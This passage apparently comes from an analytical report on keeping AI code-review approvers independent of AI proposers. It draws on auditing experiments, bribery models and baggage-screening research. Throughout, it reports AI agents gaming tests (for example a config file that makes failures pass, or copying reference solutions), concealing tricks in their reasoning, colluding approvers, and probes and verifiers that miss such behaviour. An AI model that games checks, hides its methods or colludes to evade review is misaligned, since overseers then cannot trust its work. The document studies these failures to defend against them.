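Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of recognised gaming changes that the approver accepts without and with the shared reward. If each condition uses different changes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

recognised changes in each condition.

| Accepted without shared reward | Accepted with shared reward | Recognised changes per condition |
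|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |

An approver that recognises only 80% of planted changes needs 173 of them to supply 138 recognised ones.

A model can judge the same changes under both conditions, which takes fewer. If D is the share of changes whose verdict differs between the conditions, and Δ is the difference in acceptance, the number needed is about

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²))² / Δ².

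If acceptance rises from 5% to 15% and 12% of verdicts differ, 92 recognised changes, each judged twice, are enough to detect the increase. In the worked example, 17 changes might switch from rejection to acceptance under the shared reward and one might switch the other way. The estimated effect would then be 28 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 15 to 41, so the team could be confident that the reward matters but not sure how much. Judging one change a hundred times is no substitute for judging a hundred changes, because it shows only how the approver treats that one change.

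### Planted changes that give themselves away

Planting too many gaming changes in a test can make an approver look more independent than it is. Under the earlier decision rule, an inspection was worth about five minutes of the approver's time when 5% of changes were gaming. If half the changes in a test are gaming, the same inspection is worth fifty minutes, which gives the approver a reason to inspect changes that it doesn't have in normal work.

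Planted changes should therefore be rare. Adding 20 a month to the running example's queue raises the share of changes that game the tests from 5% to about 7%, but at that rate the team needs three months to collect 60 verdicts on them. A model can review copies of a realistic queue in parallel, which takes far less time. In a live queue, the merge system has to stop any approved planted change before it reaches users.

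The approver might also recognise a planted change by its author name, its timing or an unusually neat trick. To check, the team can ask a separate model to tell planted changes from gaming changes that agents wrote unprompted. If the model can tell them apart, the approver may be reacting to signs that a change was planted and not to the gaming.

The choice of tricks also affects the result. Deshpande and colleagues found that models identified mechanical tricks, such as modified tests, much better than those that depend on context, such as leaked information. A set consisting mostly of edited tests would make the approver look better than it is, so the team should report results for each kind of trick separately and add new kinds as it finds ones that the approver missed in real use.

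Old planted changes can also stop resembling what current agents do. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo, Luu and colleagues found confirmed gaming on 24% of the compared tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. The test conditions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. A common trick was to copy the reference solution from the project's version history. The copied code may work, so the team has to decide whether its approver should judge how an agent reached a solution or only whether the solution works.

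### Blind spots that proposer and approver share

Models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

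Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judging. Their measure builds on a simpler one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, k is 0.67. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers, and how strongly. Across nine judges and 39 other models, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

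More recently, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions. Surprising events probably account for part of this correlation, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. None of these studies involved approving code.

Prasad and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that judges were lenient towards their own model family, with estimated effects under three percentage points. But their judges saw the hidden test scores, which would expose a fault that judge and agent might both have missed in the code.

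In the two-step test, a shared blind spot shows up as a failure to recognise gaming, and removing the shared reward doesn't change it. Opposing the rewards wouldn't help either, because an approver rewarded for every catch would still accept a gamed change it believed was genuine. To find these blind spots, the team should have the proposer's model write some of the planted changes. If another model writes them all, the test may miss mistakes that the proposer and approver share.

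The labels must also come from outside the models, such as from a hidden test or a person, because agreement among several judges is weak evidence that a label is right. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best detectors agreed on 91% of cases, yet the best of them scored only 63%.

### Reading a model's internal state

It would be simpler to look inside the approver and see whether it has decided to let a bad change through. Researchers attempt this with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Earlier studies reported that probes could identify colluding agents almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the probes were mostly detecting that an agent had been instructed to collude.

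Their November study simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. In the reviews, a board of agents decided whether to merge a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. Some agents received a secret instruction to get the change approved. Others received the same instruction with a note saying they had declined it. Earlier tests did not include agents who had declined.

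Mohsin and Rahman measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random colluder a higher score than a random non-colluder. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the committee task, a published type of probe had an AUROC of 0.46 at telling colluders from agents that had declined. The best new probe reached 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model was processing. In code review, it fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

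They also gave agents the same instruction, let them choose whether to join, and trained a probe to distinguish those who joined from those who refused. This comes closer to detecting a decision. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of honest cases, the best version caught 45% of attempts in the committee task and 49% in code review. Its most common false alarms were for agents that were coordinating honestly.

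A shared pass rate creates a different problem, because the approver can collude without being instructed to. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on published episodes from Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, in which agents drifted into accepting each other's work. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because those agents discussed the arrangement openly. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which a company doesn't have if it uses a closed model through the developer's service.

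Probes may eventually help detect habits that come from training. In a further experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights without instructing them to collude. Their strongest probe distinguished these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the discussions in which no agent had the goal.

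## Separating the approver's pay, assignment and information from the proposer's

If a team finds that its approver is accepting changes the approver recognises as gaming, it can remove the shared reward. The team then has to decide who picks the approver, who pays it, how to set the payment and what information to show it. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence on the first three decisions. It changed all three for auditors who measured factories' pollution.

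### Auditors chosen by the plants they audited

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits by private firms in 1996 because official inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm every year. The firm visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards familiar from financial auditing. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

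Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

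Soon after the audits, independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. A figure just under the limit presumably attracted less attention than a very low one. An approver can similarly appear careful by asking for small changes of style before accepting.

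Credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate have the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is a correlation, but it fits what happened in Gujarat and is a reason to worry about software teams that let the author of a change choose who reviews it.

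### What the experiment changed

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and covered the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
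| Payment | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Backchecks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |

A backcheck is an unannounced second inspection of something the auditor has already judged. Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks, typically ten days after the audit. The colleges were licensed for a different class of plant, so they could not win audit work from the plants they visited.

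In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor on how far its readings were from those of the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not raise total pay.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. But for particles in boiler smoke, auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, while the backchecks found 14% there.

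The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference comes from a few ordinary plants with extreme readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

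Honest reports therefore changed the plants' behaviour only where a bad report was likely to be expensive. The same probably applies to AI proposers. If the proposer keeps its point for passing the tests even when the approver rejects the change, a stricter approver will stop more escapes but give the proposer no reason to game the tests less.

### The same firms under both sets of rules

The better results under the new rules weren't due to more honest firms signing up. The researchers could check this because some firms audited plants under the new rules and ordinary plants at the same time, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new rules than at an ordinary one, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms.

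The comparison also counts against two other explanations. If a higher income had made firms more honest, or if taking part in a study had made them more careful, their work should have improved at both kinds of plant. The comparison is less conclusive when the researchers subtract the backcheck reading from each audit reading to allow for real differences in pollution. The estimated effect is still in the same direction, but with the smaller sample, there would be a 12% chance of a result at least that large if the rules had no effect.

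For a team with a lenient approver, this suggests changing the terms of the job before looking for someone of better character. This is less certain to work for models. Gujarat's firms adjusted to the rules that applied at each plant, but a model that learned leniency in training may be lenient on every change, whatever the new terms are.

### Why the package has to stay together

The experiment can't show which of the new rules caused its results. Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately.

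The parts also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, they could choose lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fees. Backchecks would also be weak, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. A higher fee without backchecks gives an auditor more money for the same false report, and the auditor can hand some of that money back to the plant. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

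The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under those rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from ordinary plants stayed flat. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the pay mattered. However, the auditors had already reported higher readings in the first year, when their pay was flat and backchecks carried no stated penalty. They may have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme. Such fears don't apply to a model, so a team that backchecks one should decide in advance what happens when it fails a check.

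### Who picks the approver

Suppose the team in the running example has ten approvers. Nine of them each catch 60% of gaming changes, and the tenth accepts everything. If proposers, or the people who run them, can choose the approver, all 1,000 of the month's changes may go to the tenth, who would let in all 50 gaming changes. If the merge system assigns each change to a random approver, the tenth lets in five gaming changes a month on average and the other nine let in 18. Random assignment therefore reduces the number that get in from 50 to 23, even though no approver has become better at catching them. The assignment has to be final, to prevent the repeated submissions described earlier.

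Approvers from outside the proposing team know the code less well. This was hardly a problem in Gujarat, where auditors measured standard pollutants with standard equipment, but reading a change to an unfamiliar payment system is much harder. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

An approver from outside the proposing team can recognise fewer gaming changes than an insider and still stop as many. As a rough example, suppose an engineer from the proposing team recognises 45 of the 50 gaming changes but, under the shared reward, rejects only two thirds of them, which stops 30. An outsider who rejects 95% of the gaming changes they recognise would stop as many by recognising 32, which is 13 fewer than the insider. Unfamiliarity can also lead to false rejections. If the outsider wrongly rejects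 one more genuine change in every 50, that adds 19 false rejections a month, which is about as bad as two more escapes at the earlier ratio of nine false rejections to one escape.

A sensible compromise is to choose approvers at random for, say, six months, and to assign each of them one part of the code for that time. They can then learn that part, and the proposing team still has no say in who is chosen.

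### Who pays, and for how much time

In the running example, moving the approver's pay from the engineering director to a central budget helps only if the person in charge of that budget is not also judged on merges. The team lead should also lose any influence over the approver's promotion, or the approver will still be rewarded for approving more merges.

When the approver is a model, the closest equivalent to an audit fee is the computing budget for each review. A proposing team that pays for reviews itself has a reason to buy the cheapest available, as the plants in Gujarat did. The budget also has to cover the work. Reviewing 1,000 changes a month at six minutes each takes 100 hours. If the company pays for only 60, even an independent approver has just 3.6 minutes per change and can't do the full inspection.

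### Flat pay and a reason to look

Flat pay removes the approver's motive to approve but, as the inspection condition implies, doesn't give it one to look. Backchecks can supply the missing motive. Suppose the team backchecks one accepted change in five and that a backcheck exposes 90% of gaming. An escape then has an 18% chance of coming to light. If the approver loses 20 points for each one, as in the earlier example, its expected loss from an escape is 3.6 points. With 5% of changes gaming and an inspection that exposes 60% of them, each inspection is worth

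0.05 × 0.6 × 3.6 = 0.108 points,

or about six and a half minutes of the approver's time. That is just enough to justify the six-minute inspection, even with no payment for approvals or catches.

The team would backcheck nearly 200 changes a month. At 20 minutes each, this would add about 65 hours to the 100 hours for the first reading. A smaller sample with a heavier penalty would in theory give the same incentive, but people resent losing a large sum over one bad day, and a model in training would again get a noisy signal.

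Backchecks on code are also less conclusive than those in Gujarat. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but a second review of a code change is often just a second opinion. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected fixes that their own projects had merged. It seems fairer to penalise an approver only when the backcheck produces firmer evidence, such as the change failing a test that the task clearly required it to pass. Backcheckers need independence too. Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than the study's two years.

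### What the approver sees

An approver with independent pay can still give too much weight to the pass signal. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this in September at Meta and Duke University. They trained a small open model until it routinely gamed its tests. It most often did this by adding a configuration file that made the testing program report failures as passes. They then had this model write plans for 163 programming problems, and other models turned the plans into code.

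The bad advice affected every coding model tested. When the planner could revise its plan after each failed attempt, Claude Opus 5 gamed the tests on 2% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B on 41%. With plans from an ordinary version of the same small model, no coding model gamed the tests on more than 1% of the problems.

A separate model, the verifier, then decided whether to accept each solution. The researchers told it to act as a senior engineer reviewing a teammate's code and to judge whether the code genuinely solved the problem. In one version, the verifier saw only the problem and the code. In the other, it also saw a line stating that all the automated tests had passed. The researchers labeled a solution as gaming only if its code contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests, and failed a stricter evaluator that the trick could not affect. They hand-checked 400 such labels from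 a related experiment and found no mistakes.

The verifiers blocked most of the gaming, but most verifiers accepted more of it when they saw the line about the tests. With that line present, they also tended to accept gaming from commercial models more often than from open ones, perhaps because stronger models write more convincing code.

The extra line was accurate, but gaming changes pass too, so it should not have made any of them look more acceptable.

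Deleting the line that reports the test result doesn't hide it if only passing changes reach the approver, because the approver can work out that every change has passed. The team could also send some failing changes and withhold the test results until the approver has recorded a first verdict. Reviewing 250 failing changes a month at six minutes each would take another 25 hours. After the first verdict, the approver can look at the results, since a failed test is useful evidence of a fault, and the team can see how often a pass turns a rejection into an acceptance.

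Approvers also have reason to be cautious about the proposer's own account of its work. In two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained to game tests, the written reasoning almost always concealed the trick. In another experiment, models passed solutions along a chain, each reading examples from the one before. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro models working on hard problems, later models defended the trick in their code comments more often and more persuasively. The researchers did not test whether removing comments improves a verifier's judgement, but reading the task and the code before the explanation takes little extra effort.

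Pass records can similarly distort how work is assigned. When models divided tasks among four coders and could see each coder's past solutions and pass record, several gave tasks to the gaming coder more often than to an ordinary version of the same model. This gives the proposer that games most a larger share of the work.

### What strict approval costs

In a further test, Hu and colleagues sent each rejection back to the planner and the coder with the verifier's comments, and allowed up to four rejections per problem. They used 13 models both as coders and as verifiers. Every verifier reduced the gaming that got through, and several cut it to zero or nearly zero. When coders reviewed their own work instead, every coder gamed less, but most still produced some gaming. The two set-ups allowed different numbers of attempts, so this is only modest evidence that a separate reviewer does better.

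Even the verifiers that let through almost no gaming rejected some solutions that a manual review had confirmed as genuine. In the running example, the team loses nine or ten genuine changes a month for each percentage point of false rejections, so it can't choose a verifier by its record on gaming alone.

False rejections can also help gaming to spread. AI agents often read existing code before writing their own, and if they copy a trick from an accepted change, it may turn up in later ones. Hu and colleagues describe this with a propagation factor:

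R = k·θ₁ / u₀.

Here k is the number of earlier solutions an agent reads, θ₁ is the chance that it games the tests after seeing one gaming solution among them, and u₀ is the chance that it passes without gaming when it has seen none. While gaming is still rare, it spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. A verifier changes the factor to

R × a_H / a_N,

where a_H is the share of gaming solutions it accepts and a_N is the share of other passing solutions it accepts.

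For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was about 3.4 when the gaming examples included comments defending the trick, and less than 1 when they did not. A verifier that accepts 20% of gaming solutions and 90% of the rest would lower R from 3.4 to 0.76, and the trick would die out. If it accepted only 60% of the rest, R would be 1.13 and the trick would spread, because fewer honest examples would be left to dilute the bad ones. The 3.4 estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3), and the formula assumes that agents respond to examples in the same way whether or not a verifier has filtered them. Still, this calculation gives a team a reason to worry about false rejections beyond the annoyance they cause.

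### Improving the tests instead

A team might prefer to keep the shared reward and improve the tests until the reward does no harm. If the tests covered everything the task required, no change that gamed them could pass, and an approver rewarded for the pass rate would have no bad changes to accept. The company could then do without the backchecks, the outside approvers and the central budget.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that tests never reach that point for two reasons. First, people can't fully state what they want. They often discover an expectation only when a program violates it, and they can't write a test for a requirement they haven't thought of. Second, training against a test widens the gap between the test and the intention, because the model learns to exploit the places where the two differ. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general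 procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. This argument is weaker in practice, because people can still prove things about a particular program.

The paper's criteria for any method of checking are whether it is practical at scale, whether it reflects what the user wanted, and whether it holds up against a model that tries to exploit it. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wanted. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a strong model can fool them. Human experts cover what the user wanted well and are hard to exploit, but there are too few of them.

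The team's own results are also the best argument for working on the tests. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories, since these could reveal the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team then used a model to screen out tasks with unclear instructions or poorly matched tests, and began monitoring agents as they worked. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by gaming fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

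These are large gains, but not all of them came from better tests. Monitoring an agent's actions is closer to what an approver does, which suggests that approvers should see the log of how a change was made as well as the finished code. A count of gaming also omits any trick that nobody recognised. Matching tests to intentions remained difficult. When the screening model judged whether a task's tests fitted its instructions, its best score on a measure that combines misses and false alarms was 81%, even when it was given the correct solution. It scored above 90% when judging whether the instructions were clear.

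Suppose better tests stop four fifths of the gaming in the running example, so that ten gaming changes a month still pass. An approver rewarded on the shared pass rate accepts all ten. The organisation also gains less from having an approver, because a six-minute inspection is now worth about three minutes to it, down from about 16. The shared reward then does little harm, mostly because the approver has little left to do, and the team could reasonably merge whatever passes.

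Treating this as permanent would be risky. *The Verification Horizon* predicts that if the proposer keeps training against the new tests, it will find their gaps too. An approver paid on the pass rate will have no reason to report that this has happened. A team that relies on its tests therefore needs someone who isn't rewarded for the pass rate to review a sample of accepted changes, at least each time it retrains or replaces the proposer.

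## Paying approvers for justified rejections

Flat pay with backchecks gives an approver barely enough reason to spend six minutes on each change. A bonus for rejecting gaming changes would give the approver more reason, but a careless bonus does harm. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) explains why with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check whether the till matches the night's bills, and she is too busy to check his work. If she pays extra for a report of a mismatch, or for a report that everything matches, Bob gives her that report without counting the money. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to count.

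An approver who earns a bonus for every rejection has an incentive to reject legitimate changes, so the bonus should be paid only if someone else confirms that the change was gaming the pass rate.

### Setting the amounts

When the approver rejects a change, it attaches evidence, usually an input on which the change fails to do what the task required. A third party whose pay depends on neither side's results checks the evidence. If the change was gaming, the approver earns a bonus b. If the change was genuine, the approver pays a charge f. If the third party can't settle the case, the approver gets neither. Proposers of genuine changes have good reason to appeal, so most false rejections should come to light. If only half do, the charge has to be twice as large as if all did.

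The team also stops paying for approvals, so a = 0. The approver's threshold is then f / (f + dL + vb), where dL is its expected loss from an escape and v is the chance that the third party confirms a real catch. Setting this equal to the organisation's threshold, V / (V + H), gives

b = (f · H/V − dL) / v.

In the running example, an escape does nine times as much harm as a genuine change does good. If the charge is 1 point, nine in ten catches are confirmed and escapes carry no penalty, the bonus is 9/0.9 = 10 points. The backchecks described earlier impose an expected loss of 3.6 points per escape, which reduces the bonus to (9 − 3.6)/0.9 = 6 points.

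With a bonus of 10, an approver who stops 30 gaming changes and wrongly rejects 10 genuine ones earns about 260 points in a month. An approver who rejects all 1,000 changes without reading them earns 450 points for the 50 gaming changes and loses 950 for the rest, a net loss of 500.

If a point is worth an hour of the approver's time, though, 260 points is a lot to pay for 100 hours of reading. The ratio of the bonus to the charge sets the threshold, while their size determines how much reading is worthwhile. The team can therefore cut both by 60%, to a bonus of 4 and a charge of 0.4, without moving the 10% threshold. An inspection is then worth about six and a half minutes of the approver's time, down from 16, and the month's payment falls to 104 points.

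Small payments work only if nothing else discourages rejection. If complaints from colleagues bother the approver as much as losing 0.6 points, a false rejection is as bad for the approver as losing 1 point in total, and the threshold for rejecting rises from 10% to about 22%.

### When confirmation is slow or wrong

Third parties make two kinds of mistake, and they call for opposite corrections. If the third party often fails to confirm real catches, the bonus has to rise. If it sometimes confirms a false rejection as a catch, with probability u, rejecting a genuine change costs the approver only (1 − u)f − ub on average. The right bonus is then

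b = [(H/V)(1 − u)f − dL] / [v + (H/V)u].

With the charge at 1 point, the bonus comes to:

| Real catches confirmed | No false confirmations | 5% false confirmations | No false confirmations, with backchecks | 5% false confirmations, with backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6.3 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 15 | 8.1 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 11.4 | 18 | 6.6 |

False confirmations are the more dangerous mistake. If the bonus stays at 10 and the third party wrongly confirms one in 20 false rejections, an approver who rejects everything unread gains about 20 points a month. Lowering the bonus to 6.3 corrects the threshold but makes inspection less worthwhile. Keeping the bonus at 10 and raising the charge to about 1.6 restores both the threshold and the value of inspecting.

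If unsettled claims lapse, slow confirmation has much the same effect as missed confirmation. When half of the real catches that would have earned a bonus are still unsettled at the deadline, v falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the bonus has to double to 20. If claims don't lapse but the approver values a late payment at 80% of an immediate one, the bonus has to rise only to 12.5. If the charge is delayed equally, the threshold doesn't change, but inspection is worth a fifth less.

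### The price of staying silent

So far the approver has faced only the team's rewards, but the people behind the proposer may also offer the approver something. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In its example, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report from the engineer. The owner can then pay the worker according to the number of faults.

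The result changes when the engineer and the worker can secretly trade favours. The worker loses money for each fault the engineer reports, so both gain if the engineer reports too few and they share the worker's savings. If the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer becomes useless. Tirole expected most of these transfers to be something other than money. He also thought long relationships make them easier to enforce, which is another reason to rotate approvers.

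Preventing such a deal requires the approver to gain at least as much by reporting as the other side would give to avoid being reported. In the running example, an approver gains 9 points by rejecting a change they know is gaming, either from the bonus alone or from a smaller bonus plus the avoided backcheck penalty. Few managers would offer a favour worth that much for an ordinary change, but they might for the one change holding up a launch. Boeing's approvers also came under pressure in that situation.

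*Tax Farming Redux*, by Khan, Khwaja and Olken, tested large bonuses in the property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan, where secret deals in which inspectors lowered a bill in return for a bribe were already common. The researchers randomly assigned 218 of the department's 482 local units to one of three bonus schemes for two years. The three-person team in each of these units received on average 30% of the revenue it collected above a forecast, and many officials at least doubled their salaries.

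Revenue rose by about 10% compared with the other units. Almost all the gain came from a few valuable properties that inspectors reassessed, apparently at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported that the usual bribe had risen by about 32% and that bribes had become more frequent.

Tirole's condition helps to explain the mixed result. An owner who avoids 100 rupees of tax saves all 100, while the inspectors lose a bonus of about 30. Both sides gain from any bribe between those amounts, unless the deal has another drawback, such as a risk of exposure. The bonus therefore ended some deals and raised the bribes in the rest. A team that offers approvers a bonus well below the value of a favour should expect a similar result.

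Of the three schemes, paying for revenue alone raised current-year revenue the most, by about 16% by the second year. Adjusting the bonus for taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments reduced the gain to about 8% and improved satisfaction only slightly. A flexible scheme, which used more criteria and left room for the department's own judgement, produced a gain of about 4%, which could have been chance. These results are a reason to keep an approver's bonus simple. The bonus still has to include the charge for false rejections, because an approver who rejects everything would do more damage than a tax inspector who ignores satisfaction scores.

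A large bonus can also lead approvers to threaten to fail a genuine change unless its author does them a favour. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) show that rewards meant to stop enforcers from taking bribes give them a reason to commit this kind of extortion. In their model, an organisation may do best to tolerate some bribery but should never tolerate extortion, because extortion punishes people who did nothing wrong. They propose making the information hard to fake. For code, a failing test that anyone can rerun is much harder to fake than a written opinion.

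Ortner and Chassang (2016), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest varying the monitor's reward at random and telling only the monitor how large it is. Suppose some approvers earn 5 points for a catch and others earn 15. A manager who offers a favour worth 8 points can't tell whether it is enough, and a refused offer may lead to a complaint. But neither group of approvers then has the right threshold for rejecting. Ortner and Chassang also find that random rewards are best only under some conditions, which depend on what each side already knows.

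### Paying for violations planted on purpose

To solve Ann's problem, Rahman proposes that she secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report earns his wage without counting the money.

The payment for a correct decision on each type of change is one divided by that type's share of the labelled changes. If a team mixes changes it has already labelled into the queue, 95% of them genuine and 5% planted, it pays 1/0.95, or about 1.05 points, for accepting a genuine one and 1/0.05, or 20 points, for rejecting a planted one. An approver who accepts or rejects every labelled change without reading averages 1 point per change. One who checks and judges each correctly averages 2, so checking is worthwhile if the effort is worth less than a point. Planting fewer changes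 saves work but requires larger rewards. If only 1% are planted, rejecting one has to pay 100 points.

Planted changes also keep inspection worthwhile when real gaming is rare, which bonuses for real catches can't do. If one change in 1,000 is gaming, a bonus of 10 justifies about 20 seconds of reading per change. Adding 20 planted changes to the month's queue raises that to about seven minutes. The team knows at once whether the approver was right about a planted change, so nobody has to wait for a third party to decide.

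Catching bad changes regularly may also help approvers' morale. Marinovic and Szydlowski model a monitor of unknown ability who earns a reward for detecting manipulation. When manipulation goes undetected, the monitor becomes discouraged, and the person being monitored can keep manipulating at little risk. An approver who catches a planted change every few days has some evidence that checking is worthwhile.

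Planting changes makes ordinary changes look more suspicious. With 20 planted changes in the running example's queue, the odds that a given change is gaming rise by 40%. A genuine change that looked 8% likely to be gaming now looks 11% likely, which is above the 10% threshold for rejection. Raising the penalty for a false rejection from 1 point to 1.4 roughly cancels this effect. The correction is much larger when real gaming is almost absent. With one real case and 20 planted ones, the penalty would have to be about 21 points, and the approver would then reject only changes at least 70% likely to be gaming.

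### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted cases for years. A threat-image-projection system inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. Many countries require these systems. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of the inserted images to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

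Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% for projected threats at one European airport. They had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for having sampled extra misses, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners may therefore learn to look for flaws in the projection, in which case a high hit rate partly measures how well they spot fakes.

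The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms. Each false alarm sends a harmless bag to a second search, usually by hand or with an explosives detector, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. The best evidence on false alarms comes from laboratory studies of people looking for rare targets.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. In one version of their task, two volunteers examined each image, and 4% of images contained a target. In the other, one volunteer examined each image, and added images with known targets raised the share to 44%. The volunteers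 knew about the added images and received feedback on them. The total workload was the same in both versions.

With letters as targets, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, up from 13.5. Planting should produce this extra inspection. They seemed to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. A second experiment, which used blurred discs that resembled tumours, had much the same result. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their comparison was demanding because it compared one reader with planted cases to two readers without them.

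Other studies found the same trade-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier team's tests of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they too increased false alarms. Professionals may benefit more, as Chen and Howe cite studies in which such bursts also improved cervical-cancer and airport screeners' ability to distinguish targets from harmless images.

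*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which higher rewards for rare targets improved detection, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. This suggests planting flawed changes for human approvers to find before increasing their bonus. It also makes the charge for false rejections essential with either approach.

### How bonus schemes fail and what the records show

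A count of confirmed catches is a poor guide to whether a scheme is working. An approver who makes 15 catches in a month may have found 60% of 25 gaming changes or 30% of 50. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser make the more general point that monitors can produce the same number of detections with different levels of effort. The records need to include the share of planted changes caught, the share of rejections confirmed and the time spent on each change.

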